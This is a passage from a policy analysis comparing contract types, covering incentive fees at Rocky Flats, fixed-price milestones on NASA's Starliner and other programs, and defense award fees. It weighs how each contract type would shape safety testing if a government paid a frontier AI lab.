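In December 2000, Kaiser-Hill estimated its chance of finishing by the target date at 15 percent. It declared the cleanup complete on October 13, 2005, 14 months early, and the department accepted the work that December. According to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006), the closure contract cost just over $4.1 billion, including a fee of $510 million. That fee was about 14 percent of the contract's other costs, a far higher rate than the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore could earn a few years later. Kaiser-Hill paid about $100 million of its fee to its workers.

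The fee exceeded the original $460 million maximum because the department raised the limit in 2003. By then, Kaiser-Hill was confident of earning the maximum and had stopped pushing to save more time or money. The department offered up to $100 million more and eventually paid $49 million of that for a further $129 million reduction in cost. But under the higher limit, extra spending on safety would again reduce Kaiser-Hill's profit.

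Kaiser-Hill's two contracts together cost about $7.7 billion. GAO puts the whole cleanup at about $10 billion in 2005 dollars, including federal staff, pensions and decades of monitoring. Comparing the $10 billion with the old $36 billion estimate makes the closure contract look better than it was, because the old plan would have kept the site running until about 2070 and the department had dropped it before signing the closure contract. Department officials said the site closed $530 million under budget, which is a fairer measure of what the contract achieved.

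### Safety as the deadline approached

Safety got worse at first. In fiscal year 2000, which included the first eight months of the closure contract, violations of the site's safety requirements rose to 49 from 27 the year before. Most were breaches of procedure, but some could have caused serious injuries, and one set of breaches shut a waste storage building for three months. In August 2000, the Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Kaiser-Hill Company, LLC* (2000) cited the company for skipping required checks for combustible gas. The department had already fined Kaiser-Hill $82,500 in August 1999 for problems with its purchasing in 1997 and 1998. It added $55,000 early in 2000 because the company had not properly made the corrections it promised, as EHS Today's *Contractor Cited for Failing to Correct Nuclear Safety Violations* (2000) reports.

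The Department of Energy cut Kaiser-Hill's fee by $410,000 in 2000, about 0.1 percent of the target fee. In January 2001, the department's local manager wrote to the company's president that management was inadequate "at every level and in each project" to ensure safe operations. In July, the department's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2001) proposed a $385,000 penalty for several events and program failures that affected nuclear safety.

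Kaiser-Hill drew up a safety plan in response to the department's concerns. Its top managers became more involved, its planners began to analyze the hazards of each job with the workers, and a new course let workers practice with their tools in a simulated work area. GAO found that overall safety performance improved after 2001, and by the end of 2004 the injury rates were very low:

| Cases per 100 full-time workers | July 1995 | End of 2004 | Contract limit | US construction industry, 2004 |
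|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | 7.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Injuries causing lost workdays | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Comparing two dates nine years apart cannot show when the improvement happened. Kaiser-Hill was already reporting lower injury rates at the start of 2001, when its record on nuclear safety rules was getting worse. So a site's injury rates can fall while its controls on plutonium deteriorate.

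Serious lapses continued after 2001. In March 2003, air flowed the wrong way through a building's ventilation and spread radioactive material into several rooms. In May, a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed chamber for handling plutonium, as workers dismantled it. The department proposed a $522,500 penalty for these and other failures, according to EHS Today's *DOE Cites Kaiser-Hill Co. for Nuclear Safety Rule Violations* (2004). During cleanup of another building, water used for decontamination escaped through underground pipes that workers had not plugged properly. The water carried americium, a radioactive metal, into the site's ponds, and Kaiser-Hill had to treat about 26 million gallons.

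Workers got hurt far less often as the deadline approached, but the evidence on nuclear safety is mixed. Violations rose in the first months of the closure contract, and nuclear safety generally improved only after the department intervened in 2001, so the fee alone did not make the site safe. The department had about 190 employees there to oversee the work.

### Why the cleanup finished early

GAO's 2006 review attributes the early finish to the incentive fee, a faster regulatory process, favorable site conditions, and success in overcoming technical and other obstacles. GAO got these explanations from the contractor, the department and the regulators, who all had some stake in the project's success. It did not evaluate whether the contract was cost-effective.

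Several conditions made the site easier to clean. The dry climate limited erosion, thick layers of rock protected the deep drinking water, plutonium clung to the soil instead of dissolving, and thick concrete floors had contained many of the spills. These conditions can explain why a fast cleanup was possible, but not why it began when it did. They already existed before 1995, when the site was producing many studies and no real cleanup, according to an account in Government Executive's *Rocky Flats nuclear cleanup effort finally on track* (2002).

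Regulators helped Kaiser-Hill finish early. The state of Colorado and the federal Environmental Protection Agency let the company clean up one area at a time while the wider studies continued. Colorado had at least 14 days to comment on each document but sometimes approved work the same day. State officials said the company could not have finished so early if they had taken all the time they were allowed.

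Better techniques removed some of the obstacles. Kaiser-Hill found that it could wipe gloveboxes with a chemical solution and ship even large ones whole, so workers no longer had to cut them into small pieces. This was faster, cheaper, and presumably safer for workers. The incentive fee gave Kaiser-Hill a reason to look for such methods, so it deserves part of the credit for the technical success. But the fee could not solve every problem. An automated system for packaging plutonium kept breaking down, and the packaging finished more than a year late and at least $50 million over budget.

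The events of 2003 are better evidence that the incentive worked than the early finish is. Kaiser-Hill stopped pushing for savings when more savings would earn it nothing, and costs fell further after the department offered more money. But incentive fees did not reliably control costs on defense contracts, and a government that copied the Rocky Flats formula without its steady funding and quick regulators might get a much worse result.

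### How demanding the target was

By 2003, with more than two years of work left, Kaiser-Hill was within reach of the maximum fee, which suggests the target cost was too generous. The company had run the site for almost five years before the closure contract began, so it probably knew more than the department about the likely cost. It also faced no rival bidder, and it would have received the full target fee even after a $200 million overrun.

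Its 15 percent estimate suggests that the target was not easy, since a company with an easy target should have expected to finish on time. But that estimate also came from Kaiser-Hill, and such estimates were unstable. Less than two years earlier, its risk analysis had put the chance of closing the site by 2010 at only 1 percent. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006) acknowledges that the site's contamination had not been fully surveyed when Kaiser-Hill signed. The $510 million probably paid for some luck as well as good work, and nobody can say how much of each.

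### Checking the cleanup

A contractor that earns more by finishing early and cheaply may be tempted to leave contamination behind. The department checked for this less carefully than it had agreed to. It never did the required independent assessments of Kaiser-Hill's data, and an official could not explain why. It also canceled part of a planned outside review of the radiation scans without documenting its reasons.

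GAO examined Kaiser-Hill's quality controls and found them robust. Colorado tested water and some buildings independently, and its results agreed with Kaiser-Hill's. There is no sign that the company falsified its results, but the department took a risk by relying on the company so heavily. The department also paid the $510 million before the regulators made their final decision on whether the cleanup was sufficient.

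The required level of cleanup depended on how people would use the land. Congress decided in 2001 that Rocky Flats would become a wildlife refuge, so the soil had to be safe for refuge workers and visitors but did not have to be safe for residents. After local groups objected to the original limit, the agencies agreed to clean up surface soil with more than 50 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of plutonium per gram, instead of 651. They allowed up to 3,000 picocuries per gram at depths of three to six feet. Kaiser-Hill could earn more by meeting these limits cheaply, but it could not relax them on its own.

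### Whether the same approach would suit a frontier lab

Officials could see whether Kaiser-Hill had demolished the buildings, and they could measure the contamination left in the soil. A frontier model has no comparable end state, because a lab can finish a training run on a known date without anyone knowing everything the model can do. An early-completion bonus would better suit a defined security job, such as moving model weights to isolated machines.

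The hazard at Rocky Flats also shrank as the work advanced. Dismantling a glovebox could release plutonium, but each shipment off the site left less of it near Denver. Finishing early therefore reduced the time that people lived near the hazard. By contrast, training a more capable model usually increases the harm it could do, and finishing early leaves less time to prepare safeguards. A bonus for speed would also encourage the lab to cut its testing short, even if the government believes that speed makes it safer by keeping it ahead of a rival.

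Kaiser-Hill's workers also had a personal reason to be careful. Bonuses for hourly staff depended mainly on the schedule, but they would have been the first to breathe in any plutonium that escaped. Engineers at an AI lab face no similar danger at work, and the worst consequences of a mistake could fall on people outside the project.

Accidents at Rocky Flats also tended to stop work, so carelessness cost the contractor money. Regulators always had staff on site and could halt anything they considered unsafe. An AI lab, by contrast, might not notice a dangerous failure for months, or might notice it and carry on. The government could put inspectors in the lab with the power to stop a training run, but a lab that loses money at every stoppage has less reason to look for dangerous abilities in its models. Automatically extending the deadline to allow for safety testing would reduce that loss,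 but the extension should not cover delays the lab causes by breaking a safety rule.

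## Paying a fixed price in milestones

Within the limits of its cost formula, Kaiser-Hill lost 30 cents of fee for each extra dollar it spent at Rocky Flats. A contractor with a fixed price loses the whole dollar, even if it spends that dollar on a safety test. NASA bought its newest crewed spacecraft at fixed prices. Boeing and SpaceX signed the same kind of contract in 2014, and their records since then have been very different.

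### How milestone payments work

The contract divides the price among milestones, such as a design review, a ground test and a test flight. Each milestone has a payment and a list of what the contractor must show to earn it. The contractor covers its own costs until the government accepts the evidence.

Suppose a lab agrees to train and test a model for $1,100 million and expects to spend $1,000 million, or $50 million a month for 20 months. The government will pay $220 million at each of five milestones, four months apart. By the first milestone, the lab has spent $200 million and received nothing.

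The lab then considers an extra test campaign that costs $40 million and takes two months. Under the cost and schedule incentives in the earlier example, this campaign reduced the lab's fee by $18 million. Here it reduces the lab's profit by the full $40 million, from $100 million to $60 million. If the lab runs the campaign before the first milestone, it also has to finance its $200 million for two more months, which adds about $3.3 million in interest at 10 percent a year. The interest is small compared with the cost of the tests, but a company that can't borrow more may run out of cash. The lab is probably most tempted to skip a test just before a milestone, when it has done nearly all the work and is about to be paid $220 million.

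A fixed price encourages some testing. The contractor pays to repair any flaw that would keep the government from accepting the product, so it saves money by finding such flaws early. It has much less reason to look for flaws that the acceptance test would miss.

### What the owner of a product loses from an accident

On the other hand, a company may have more to lose from an accident than its customer does. Under NASA's commercial contracts, the company owns the spacecraft and sells rides on it. A fatal accident could ground the spacecraft for years and drive away other buyers.

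Suppose an accident would cost the company $3 billion in future profits, and the $40 million test campaign would make an accident 2 percentage points less likely. The campaign is then worth $60 million to the company, which should run it without being told to. A company that expects only $1 billion in future profits gains $20 million from the same campaign and will skip it.

Neither company counts harm to other people unless it is liable for it. If the accident would also do $50 billion of damage to the public, the campaign is worth over $1 billion to society, but the second company still skips it. Ownership therefore protects safety best when the company expects many future sales and the damage would fall mainly on itself and its customers, which is more true of a spacecraft than of a frontier model.

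### Boeing's crewed test flight

NASA needed new spacecraft because it had retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and was buying seats from Russia. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by the agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), lists the 2014 prices as $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. Both companies promised working vehicles by 2017, according to NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, and both were late. NASA certified SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, to carry people in 2020, and the capsule had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026. NASA still has not certified Boeing's capsule, Starliner.

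Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, five of its thrusters failed, and it could no longer move toward the station or fully control its direction. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA later sent it home empty. The two astronauts, whose trip should have lasted about a week, returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

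NASA released the investigation report in February 2026. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The report lists several hardware problems, which SpaceQ (2026) and New Space Economy summarize:

| Problem | Probable cause | Why nobody caught it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Five thrusters shut down near the station | Heat vaporized the oxidizer (the liquid that burns the fuel) and deformed Teflon valve parts | Ground tests did not reproduce the heat of a real flight |
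| Seven of eight helium manifolds leaked | Oxidizer damaged the seals, and some O-rings were the wrong size | The seal material was incompatible with the oxidizer |
| A crew module thruster failed during descent | Possibly corrosion from acid formed by leftover propellant | The investigation had not finished with this failure |
| The engines for leaving orbit lacked the required backup | A design flaw from early development | Reviewers checked complex diagrams by hand |

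The descent failure left only one thruster for that direction. If that thruster had failed too, anyone aboard would have died, according to the report as quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

Many of these problems came from weak *qualification*, the testing that shows hardware can survive the conditions it will meet in use. New Space Economy explains that the ground tests cooled the thrusters between firings so the next run could start sooner. In space, they had no such cooling, and larger engines next to them added heat. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, but the capsule recorded so little data that engineers blamed the sensors.

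NASA knew about part of the risk, because tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limit. It accepted that risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues," according to the report.

### What the investigators blamed

The report names three root causes. NASA took a hands-off approach early in the program and so never learned enough about the spacecraft. Boeing's engineering let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. NASA's program office wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk.

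Under the hands-off approach, NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases," according to the report as quoted by Zimmerman in *NASA on Starliner*. The report attributes this to the program's Space Act Agreement, a funding deal outside the normal purchasing rules, and to related guidance. NASA used such agreements for the first rounds of development, before it signed the 2014 contracts. Later, each side misunderstood the other's role. NASA often assumed that Boeing was enforcing strict standards on its subcontractors, while Boeing believed that NASA was accepting the risks of the design.

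Schedule pressure made this worse. During the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. An eight-month test is hard to justify when the launch always seems to be four months away. Investigators found that being so close to launch for so long had limited work to reduce risk and worn people out.

None of the three root causes is that Boeing skipped tests to save money. The artificial cooling of the thrusters comes closest, but engineers on a cost-reimbursement contract might also have wanted quicker tests. The fixed price may therefore plausibly have affected Boeing's testing, but this is unproven.

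A fixed price also doesn't require a hands-off approach. NASA could have paid a fixed price and still demanded full test data. But under a fixed-price contract, a buyer that asks for extra tests after signing usually has to pay for the change, which gives it a reason not to ask.

### Boeing's losses and NASA's extra payments

Fixed-price contracts are supposed to make the contractor pay for its mistakes, and Boeing's Starliner contract largely did. Zimmerman writes in *NASA's IG* that Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on Starliner by mid-2026, but he gives no source for the figure. Starliner was still not certified, and a company that has already lost that much has good reason to resist another expensive test.

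The fixed prices were also not final. In 2019, NASA's auditors found that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above them to avoid a feared gap in flights, NDTV reported. The auditors questioned $187 million of that as unnecessary. NASA had paid partly because it worried that Boeing might leave the program, according to SpaceNews. *Boeing Statement Regarding OIG Report on NASA’s Commercial Crew Program*, published by SpaceRef, strongly disputed the auditors' conclusions on pricing and readiness.

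A second audit, in June 2026, found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of Boeing's long experience in space, and had accepted the company's unrealistic schedules. NASA did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training, so it never fully analyzed the simulation failures. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million in payments because NASA had authorized further Boeing flights before anyone knew whether they would happen.

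The audit's first recommendation was that NASA defer payments for one of those later flights until it certifies Starliner. NASA agreed with all six recommendations (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). Deferring payment protects public money, but it also puts more financial pressure on Boeing to get Starliner certified, so certification has to be strict enough that Boeing can't earn it with weak evidence.

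NASA would have trouble being strict if it badly needed the product. Witnesses told the investigators that managers believed their program could succeed only if Starliner launched. Some engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Concern for the program's reputation also influenced the decision not to declare a mishap in 2024, according to a letter from NASA's administrator quoted by EarthSky.

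### What SpaceX's record says about the contract

SpaceX worked for NASA under the same type of contract as Boeing, for a much lower price, and produced a capsule that works. Zimmerman concludes that Boeing was the problem and that closer supervision would only punish better companies. The comparison at least shows that a fixed price doesn't make a crewed spacecraft unsafe regardless of who builds it. Boeing has also struggled under a cost-plus contract, for which NASA rated its work on a rocket stage "unsatisfactory" in 2025.

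But the two companies started from different positions. SpaceX had flown a cargo version of its capsule to the station since 2012, so it had years of flight data before it carried anyone. NASA may also have examined SpaceX more closely because it was overconfident in Boeing. SpaceX had serious trouble too. One of its capsules exploded during a ground test in April 2019, but the test served its purpose, and nobody was aboard.

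SpaceX could also expect to profit from its capsule for longer. It was already selling cargo flights, and it launched its capsules on its own rocket. Starliner was designed for a station that NASA plans to retire around 2030, and it flies on the Atlas V, which is also near retirement. The investigators doubted that Starliner had a long-term future. If the repeat-sales argument is right, Boeing had less reason than SpaceX to spend its own money on its capsule's safety, although a death would have hurt Boeing's reputation in its other businesses.

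Two companies are too few to separate these explanations. A fixed price may be harmless for a company with a mature design and money to spend, but harmful for one that is late and losing money. Officials usually don't learn which kind they have hired until after they sign the contract.

### Lunar landers

NASA has since used fixed prices for harder projects. SpaceX won a contract in 2021 to develop a lander that will carry astronauts to the Moon's surface, and Blue Origin won another in 2023. By March 2026, SpaceX's contract had grown by $253 million, or 6 percent, and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, according to the audit quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026).

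The auditors credited NASA's approach with controlling costs, partly because NASA had negotiated contract changes that benefited both sides at no charge. But these percentages measure only what NASA owes. If a lander costs twice as much to build as the company expected, the contract price stays the same and the company covers the extra cost.

Both landers are late, and SpaceX's will not be ready for a landing in June 2027. The same audit raised safety concerns. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that NASA was not following its own "test like you fly" principle for the uncrewed demonstration flights and had not ensured that SpaceX's lander would meet the manual control requirement. David (2026) quotes the auditors' finding of gaps in testing and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident. A more realistic demonstration would reduce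 these gaps, but NASA might have to pay extra for it, which would make the cost figures less favorable.

### Spacesuits

In 2022, NASA hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace to develop new spacesuits and provide them as a service. The contracts had fixed prices even though nobody had designed and produced a fully operational new suit for NASA since the 1970s. An independent review board found in August 2023 that few of the conditions for a successful fixed-price contract were present, but that it was too late to change the contract. NASA's auditors later agreed that the contract type did not suit the technical and financial risks, according to Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG*.

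NASA and Collins agreed to remove Collins's task orders in 2024, which left Axiom as the only developer of the new suits under these contracts. As of January 2026, Axiom planned to demonstrate its two suits in late 2027, more than a year and a half late. NASA had hired two companies so that they would compete. A buyer paying a fixed price isn't obliged to keep a contractor that can't do the job, but the fixed price doesn't ensure that a replacement is available.

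### The HALO station module

HALO was to be the living quarters of Gateway, a small space station in orbit around the Moon. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) reports that NASA hired Northrop Grumman without competition in 2019 and changed the contract to a firm fixed price in 2021, which brought its total value to $1.3 billion. In September 2024, NASA changed it again, to cost-plus-award-fee, because it had found a fixed price difficult to administer for a development project. The contract's value rose to $1.8 billion, so the government took on at least part of the risk it had earlier paid Northrop Grumman to bear.

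The original launch target under the fixed-price contract was November 2024, although several analyses put the chance of meeting it below 1 percent. Two years later, the target had slipped to October 2025, and an independent board put the chance of meeting that date at zero. It warned that the unrealistic schedule "may be driving suboptimal engineering decisions during development." Investigators found much the same on Starliner, though this project did not yet involve a crew.

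NASA also bought HALO before it had settled what the station needed. In 2020, for example, it decided to launch HALO on the same rocket as another module, which raised concerns that the pair would be too heavy. Each time a buyer changes its requirements like this, the two sides have to renegotiate the fixed price.

Switching to cost reimbursement did not save the project. A subcontractor found corrosion throughout the main structure in 2025, and NASA stopped the work in April 2026. Based on trends after the switch, the auditors projected that NASA would not have received HALO until July 2031. Cost growth was no better on the three other Artemis systems in the same audit, whose cost-plus contracts at least doubled in value.

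### Fixed-price development in defense

The best-known recent defense case is the KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. Boeing won the development contract in 2011. The contract capped what the government would pay, and Boeing has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the program. The Air Force began accepting the planes in 2019 despite known defects in the camera system that operators use to guide the refueling boom, but it withheld part of the payment for each plane until Boeing fixed the defects.

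The ceiling protected the budget, as it did with Starliner. But the Air Force needed tankers, so it accepted planes that did not fully meet the requirements. Withholding some of the money is a reasonable compromise when a defect is visible and operators can work around it. It would be a poor way to handle a model too dangerous for the government to use or release.

Statistical comparisons of contract types, such as Fisher's, measured cost growth rather than testing or accidents, so they provide little evidence about whether fixed prices weaken safety. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on theory and a few histories.

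### When a fixed price is defensible

A fixed price is easier to defend if the requirements won't change. HALO's requirements did change, and those for a frontier training run probably would too, because the lab may discover halfway through that the model needs safeguards nobody had planned. A fixed price would be better suited to building a secure data center to a published standard.

The acceptance test also has to catch unsafe work. Thruster tests that include realistic heat can do this for a spacecraft. For an AI model, a good result may mean only that the evaluator did not look hard enough. If nobody can write a test that a dangerous product would fail, the buyer pays for the milestone whether or not the product is safe.

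The government needs the right to inspect the work before acceptance, and it needs people who will use that right. NASA had some rights to Boeing's simulator data but did not use them, and its auditors now warn that staff shortages may weaken oversight further. A contract should therefore specify what inspectors can see, when they can see it, and what they can stop. It can also set a price in advance for each extra round of testing, so that officials could order more tests during the project without renegotiating the whole contract or making the contractor pay for them.

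Officials should also ask whether they could reject the product in practice. If only two or three labs can do the work, a lab that is losing money can threaten to leave, as NASA feared Boeing would. The government may then pay more or accept less than the contract requires.

### A milestone for reaching a capability

The most natural milestone for a frontier model, a target score on a test of its abilities, is also the most troubling. Suppose the government will pay the $220 million when the model scores 80 percent on a programming test. The model has reached 76 percent, and the lab sees signs that the model can break into computer systems. Two more weeks of training would probably earn the payment. A three-month pause would delay it and cost up to $150 million at the lab's usual spending rate, more than the $100 million profit the lab expected from the whole contract. Even if the lab could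 halve its spending during the pause, the pause would cost $75 million.

A contract can also set a capability milestone beyond a capability threshold. Suppose the lab's safety rules require a halt at a level of hacking ability that models tend to reach when they score about 75 percent on the programming test. A milestone above that score pays the lab for a result that its rules forbid until it has added safeguards. The lab then wants a high score on the programming test and a low score on the hacking test. Labs can find much to dispute in such scores, as METR's three estimates for one model showed.

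Because a near miss earns nothing, the lab may also train a somewhat larger model than it needs to reach the target, and the extra ability could be dangerous. Paying in smaller steps, such as $55 million for each percentage point from 77 to 80, would reduce this problem but would still reward every step toward the threshold. The contract could instead pay for evidence of safety testing, provided that officials are willing to reject the evidence even when they badly want the model.

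## Paying a fee that officials judge after the work

With a milestone payment, officials must accept or reject the work. An award fee lets them pay part of the money and consider things that no acceptance test measures, such as how hard a lab looked for dangerous abilities in its model. In principle, this makes the award fee a good way to pay for safety work, but officials have tended to pay most of it regardless of the contractor's performance. At Rocky Flats in the 1980s, they did so while the plant had serious safety problems.

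### One evaluation period

An award-fee plan lists the criteria for a period, usually six months, with the weight of each criterion and the fee available. Officials can change the criteria and weights from one period to the next, so a government could give safety more weight as a model approached a capability threshold.

GAO describes the usual procedure at the Defense Department. Officials monitor particular parts of the work and report on the contractor's performance, and the program's staff compile these reports for an evaluation board. The contractor can submit its own assessment and brief the board. The board then recommends a rating to the fee-determining official, usually a more senior person outside the program, who makes an initial decision. The contractor can appeal that decision to the same official. After the final decision, the contracting officer authorizes payment.

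*Subpart 16.4* ties each rating to a share of the fee:

| Rating | Share of the available fee | Significant criteria the contractor has exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100 percent | Almost all |
| Very good | 76–90 percent | Many |
| Good | 51–75 percent | Some |
| Satisfactory | At most 50 percent | None required |
| Unsatisfactory | None | Has failed to meet the overall requirements |

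For any rating above unsatisfactory, the contractor must also have met the contract's cost, schedule and technical requirements overall.

Suppose a $1 billion contract with an AI lab has an award-fee pool of $80 million, or $20 million for each of four periods. The plan pays the same percentage of the fee as the lab's weighted score. For one period, the board gives these scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
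|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | 30 percent | 92 | 27.6 |
| Safety testing and security | 40 percent | 60 | 24.0 |
| Schedule | 15 percent | 90 | 13.5 |
| Cost control | 15 percent | 80 | 12.0 |
| Total | 100 percent | | 77.1 |

The lab receives 77.1 percent of $20 million, or about $15.4 million. Its overall score falls in the "very good" band, although it scored only 60 on safety. With a safety score of zero, it would still score 53.1 overall, which falls in the "good" band and pays $10.6 million. A plan can prevent this by paying nothing for the period unless the safety score reaches a minimum.

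An award fee can also make extra testing profitable. The two-month, $40 million test campaign in the earlier examples reduced the lab's incentive fee by $18 million. Suppose the board takes 20 points off both the cost and schedule scores because of the campaign, but adds 20 points for safety. The lab loses $1.2 million and gains $1.6 million. The board might also decide that the delay was justified and take off nothing. The lab can't be sure of the board's decision in advance, so its incentive to test depends on how it expects the board to score the campaign.

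### What GAO found in 2005

The GAO study that found frequent overruns on incentive-fee contracts is also the main evidence on award fees. It sampled 93 of 597 Defense Department contracts. Award fees appeared in 66 of the sampled contracts, and GAO obtained full payment records for 63 of them.

Contractors had received 90 percent of the available award fee on the median contract, and 93 percent in the median period. They received 70 percent or less in only 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

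GAO estimated that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees on all such contracts "regardless of outcomes." That total includes contracts that went well, so it is not an estimate of waste. GAO's complaint was that contractors on badly troubled programs also received most of their fee:

| Program | Growth in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to the main contractor | Share of available fee |
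|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7 billion (41 percent) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85 percent |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47 percent) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91 percent |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30 percent) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100 percent |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | $3.7 billion (99.5 percent) | More than 12 months | $160.4 million | 74 percent |

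The Joint Strike Fighter's contractor had not earned its full fee in every period. Its share is 100 percent because the program moved all the unearned fee into a reserve that the contractor could still earn. (The Defense Department said the program had no obligation to offer the reserve.)

Officials used this practice, called *rollover*, on an estimated 52 percent of award-fee contracts, giving contractors at least a second chance to earn $669 million. In the periods when they used it, they carried forward an average of 86 percent of the unearned fee. At that rate, a lab that missed $5 million of fee because of a poor rating, then earned 90 percent of the amount carried forward, would lose only about $1.1 million.

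GAO told a Senate subcommittee in 2006 that about half of the contracts in the sample allowed 70 percent or more of the fee for performance that the plan described as satisfactory, average or similar. Some plans also paid for marginal work.

A lack of procedures doesn't explain these results, since an estimated 91 percent of award-fee contracts had assigned monitors and 88 percent had trained board members. The officials thought award and incentive fees had improved performance on 77 percent of contracts. On award-fee contracts, they mainly cited more responsive management by contractors, even when programs fell short of their intended results. The department had never tested whether the fees worked and did not track how much it paid.

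### The defense of the officials

The Defense Department agreed with three of GAO's seven recommendations and partly agreed with the other four. It objected most clearly to limiting award fees to better-than-satisfactory work. About 60 percent of its cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no other fee, so under that rule a contractor that did only what the contract required would have made no profit. GAO replied that agencies could pay a small fixed fee for satisfactory work, normally up to 3 percent of the contract's value, and keep the award fee for better work. This seems a good answer for new contracts, but it doesn't help a contractor that has already signed one without a fixed fee.

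Some officials wanted the Department of Defense to defend its fee-determining officials (FDOs) more strongly. Gill (2011), who worked at the Space and Missile Systems Center and had spoken with managers of several programs in the study, defends them in *Why Didn't the DoD Defend Their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?* He argues that the government often causes overruns and delays itself by changing its requirements or funding, and that some problems come with building anything at the limit of current technology. He also says program managers care most about whether the system works, and cites GPS, which was late and over budget but became part of daily life.

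He also thinks the rating is useful as feedback. Many of the contractors' managers had annual bonuses tied to it, so they listened to the official.

GAO would accept part of this argument, since it also blamed the department for starting programs with unrealistic estimates and immature technology. But if a delay is weak evidence about a contractor's performance, officials need other evidence that its work was excellent, and earlier research cited by GAO found that they often did not document their reasons. GPS is also a convenient example, because the Comanche was late and over budget too, but was never delivered to the Army. Gill provides no data on whether award fees improved results.

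### The reforms

The Defense Department changed its policy in March 2006, within months of the study. It told officials to link award fees to outcomes, to use rollover only as an exception, and to let contractors earn back only part of any fee rolled over. It also said less than satisfactory work should earn no award fee.

A second memorandum, in April 2007, standardized the ratings and capped the fee for satisfactory work at half of what was available. Before using a cost-plus-award-fee contract, an agency had to explain in writing why objective targets would not work. Officials also had to report fee payments on contracts worth more than $50 million. GAO counts all of its recommendations as implemented except its proposal to stop paying award fees for satisfactory work.

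The changes then spread beyond defense. In December 2007, the White House procurement office asked other agencies to review their guidance, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. The FAR later banned rollover completely, and its *Subpart 16.4* also prohibits award fees for unsatisfactory work.

Whether officials became stricter is harder to tell. The department sent Congress an analysis of its 2007 fee decisions in October 2008, but its officials thought they would need about five years of data to judge the effect of the fees. Gill wrote in 2011 that it had become difficult, if not impossible, to get approval for a cost-plus-award-fee contract. Fewer such contracts would reduce spending on award fees even if officials kept giving the same ratings. The rating bands don't force officials to be strict, since an official who wants to pay 90 percent can still rate the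 work "very good."

### Award fees at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats weapons plant, which Rockwell International ran during the 1980s, is a more relevant case than the defense figures, none of which concern safety. Between 1986 and October 1988, the Department of Energy appraised the plant's safety three times and made 230 recommendations. GAO notes that many of them concerned poor management attention to safety and weak protection against radiation and fire.

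Rockwell still scored well in its twice-yearly evaluations and received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988, according to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety, and Health Problems* (1989). Evaluators played down significant environmental and safety problems through what GAO called "questionable classifications and omissions." They put more emphasis on production, and nobody at headquarters had to review their decisions.

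High ratings were normal in the department at the time. GAO reviewed six of its facilities for fiscal years 1987 and 1988 and found that five of the six contractors were rated very good or excellent overall. Rockwell had little reason to expect that safety problems would reduce its award fee, though this does not prove that the fee made the company careless.

The Department of Energy then changed its rules to require that safety, health and environmental work account for at least 51 percent of the award fee. A program office at headquarters had to approve each fee decision, and the department's safety office could advise. GAO also reports a new clause that let the fee-determining official withhold award fees if safety performance was unsatisfactory.

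EG&G, which replaced Rockwell at the start of 1990, received its first award-fee rating for April to June 1991. The evaluation board scored it in ten areas, and the five concerned with safety, health and the environment made up 57 percent of the total. EG&G scored 76 overall, or "satisfactory," which earned no award fee under this plan. The department's local manager, the fee-determining official, raised the score to 86, or "good," which earned EG&G its $1.7 million.

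Under the plan, a "good" rating meant that the contractor had no significant deficiencies. The board had listed 29, and GAO, which reviewed the decision in 1992, found that the manager's written justification did not address them. The manager praised EG&G for its efforts to create a safety culture, although the board had found that those efforts were not effective enough.

He did not dispute the board's findings. He thought the board had held EG&G to standards that no contractor could have met so soon at such a neglected plant, and had given it too little credit for progress. This is a reasonable argument for setting easier goals at the start of the period, but lowering the standard afterward lets the contractor miss its goals and still expect to be paid.

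The manager raised the total without changing the scores for each area, so nobody could tell how much of the fee reflected safety. He believed more than half of it did, because everything EG&G did at the plant related to safety in some way. By that reasoning, any award fee at Rocky Flats would have satisfied the 51 percent rule. GAO examined only one three-month period, but it was the first test of the new rules for EG&G, and the rules did little to constrain the manager's decision.

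### NASA's ratings through 2025

NASA also relies on award fees for large development contracts. The June 2026 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General that covered HALO also reviewed three other systems, all with award fees from the start:

| System and contractor | Original contract value | Value when NASA stopped work in 2026 | Latest reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket upper stage, Boeing | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | Unsatisfactory (period ending May 2025) |
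| Payload adapter, Dynetics | $131 million | Almost $353 million | Unsatisfactory (2025) |
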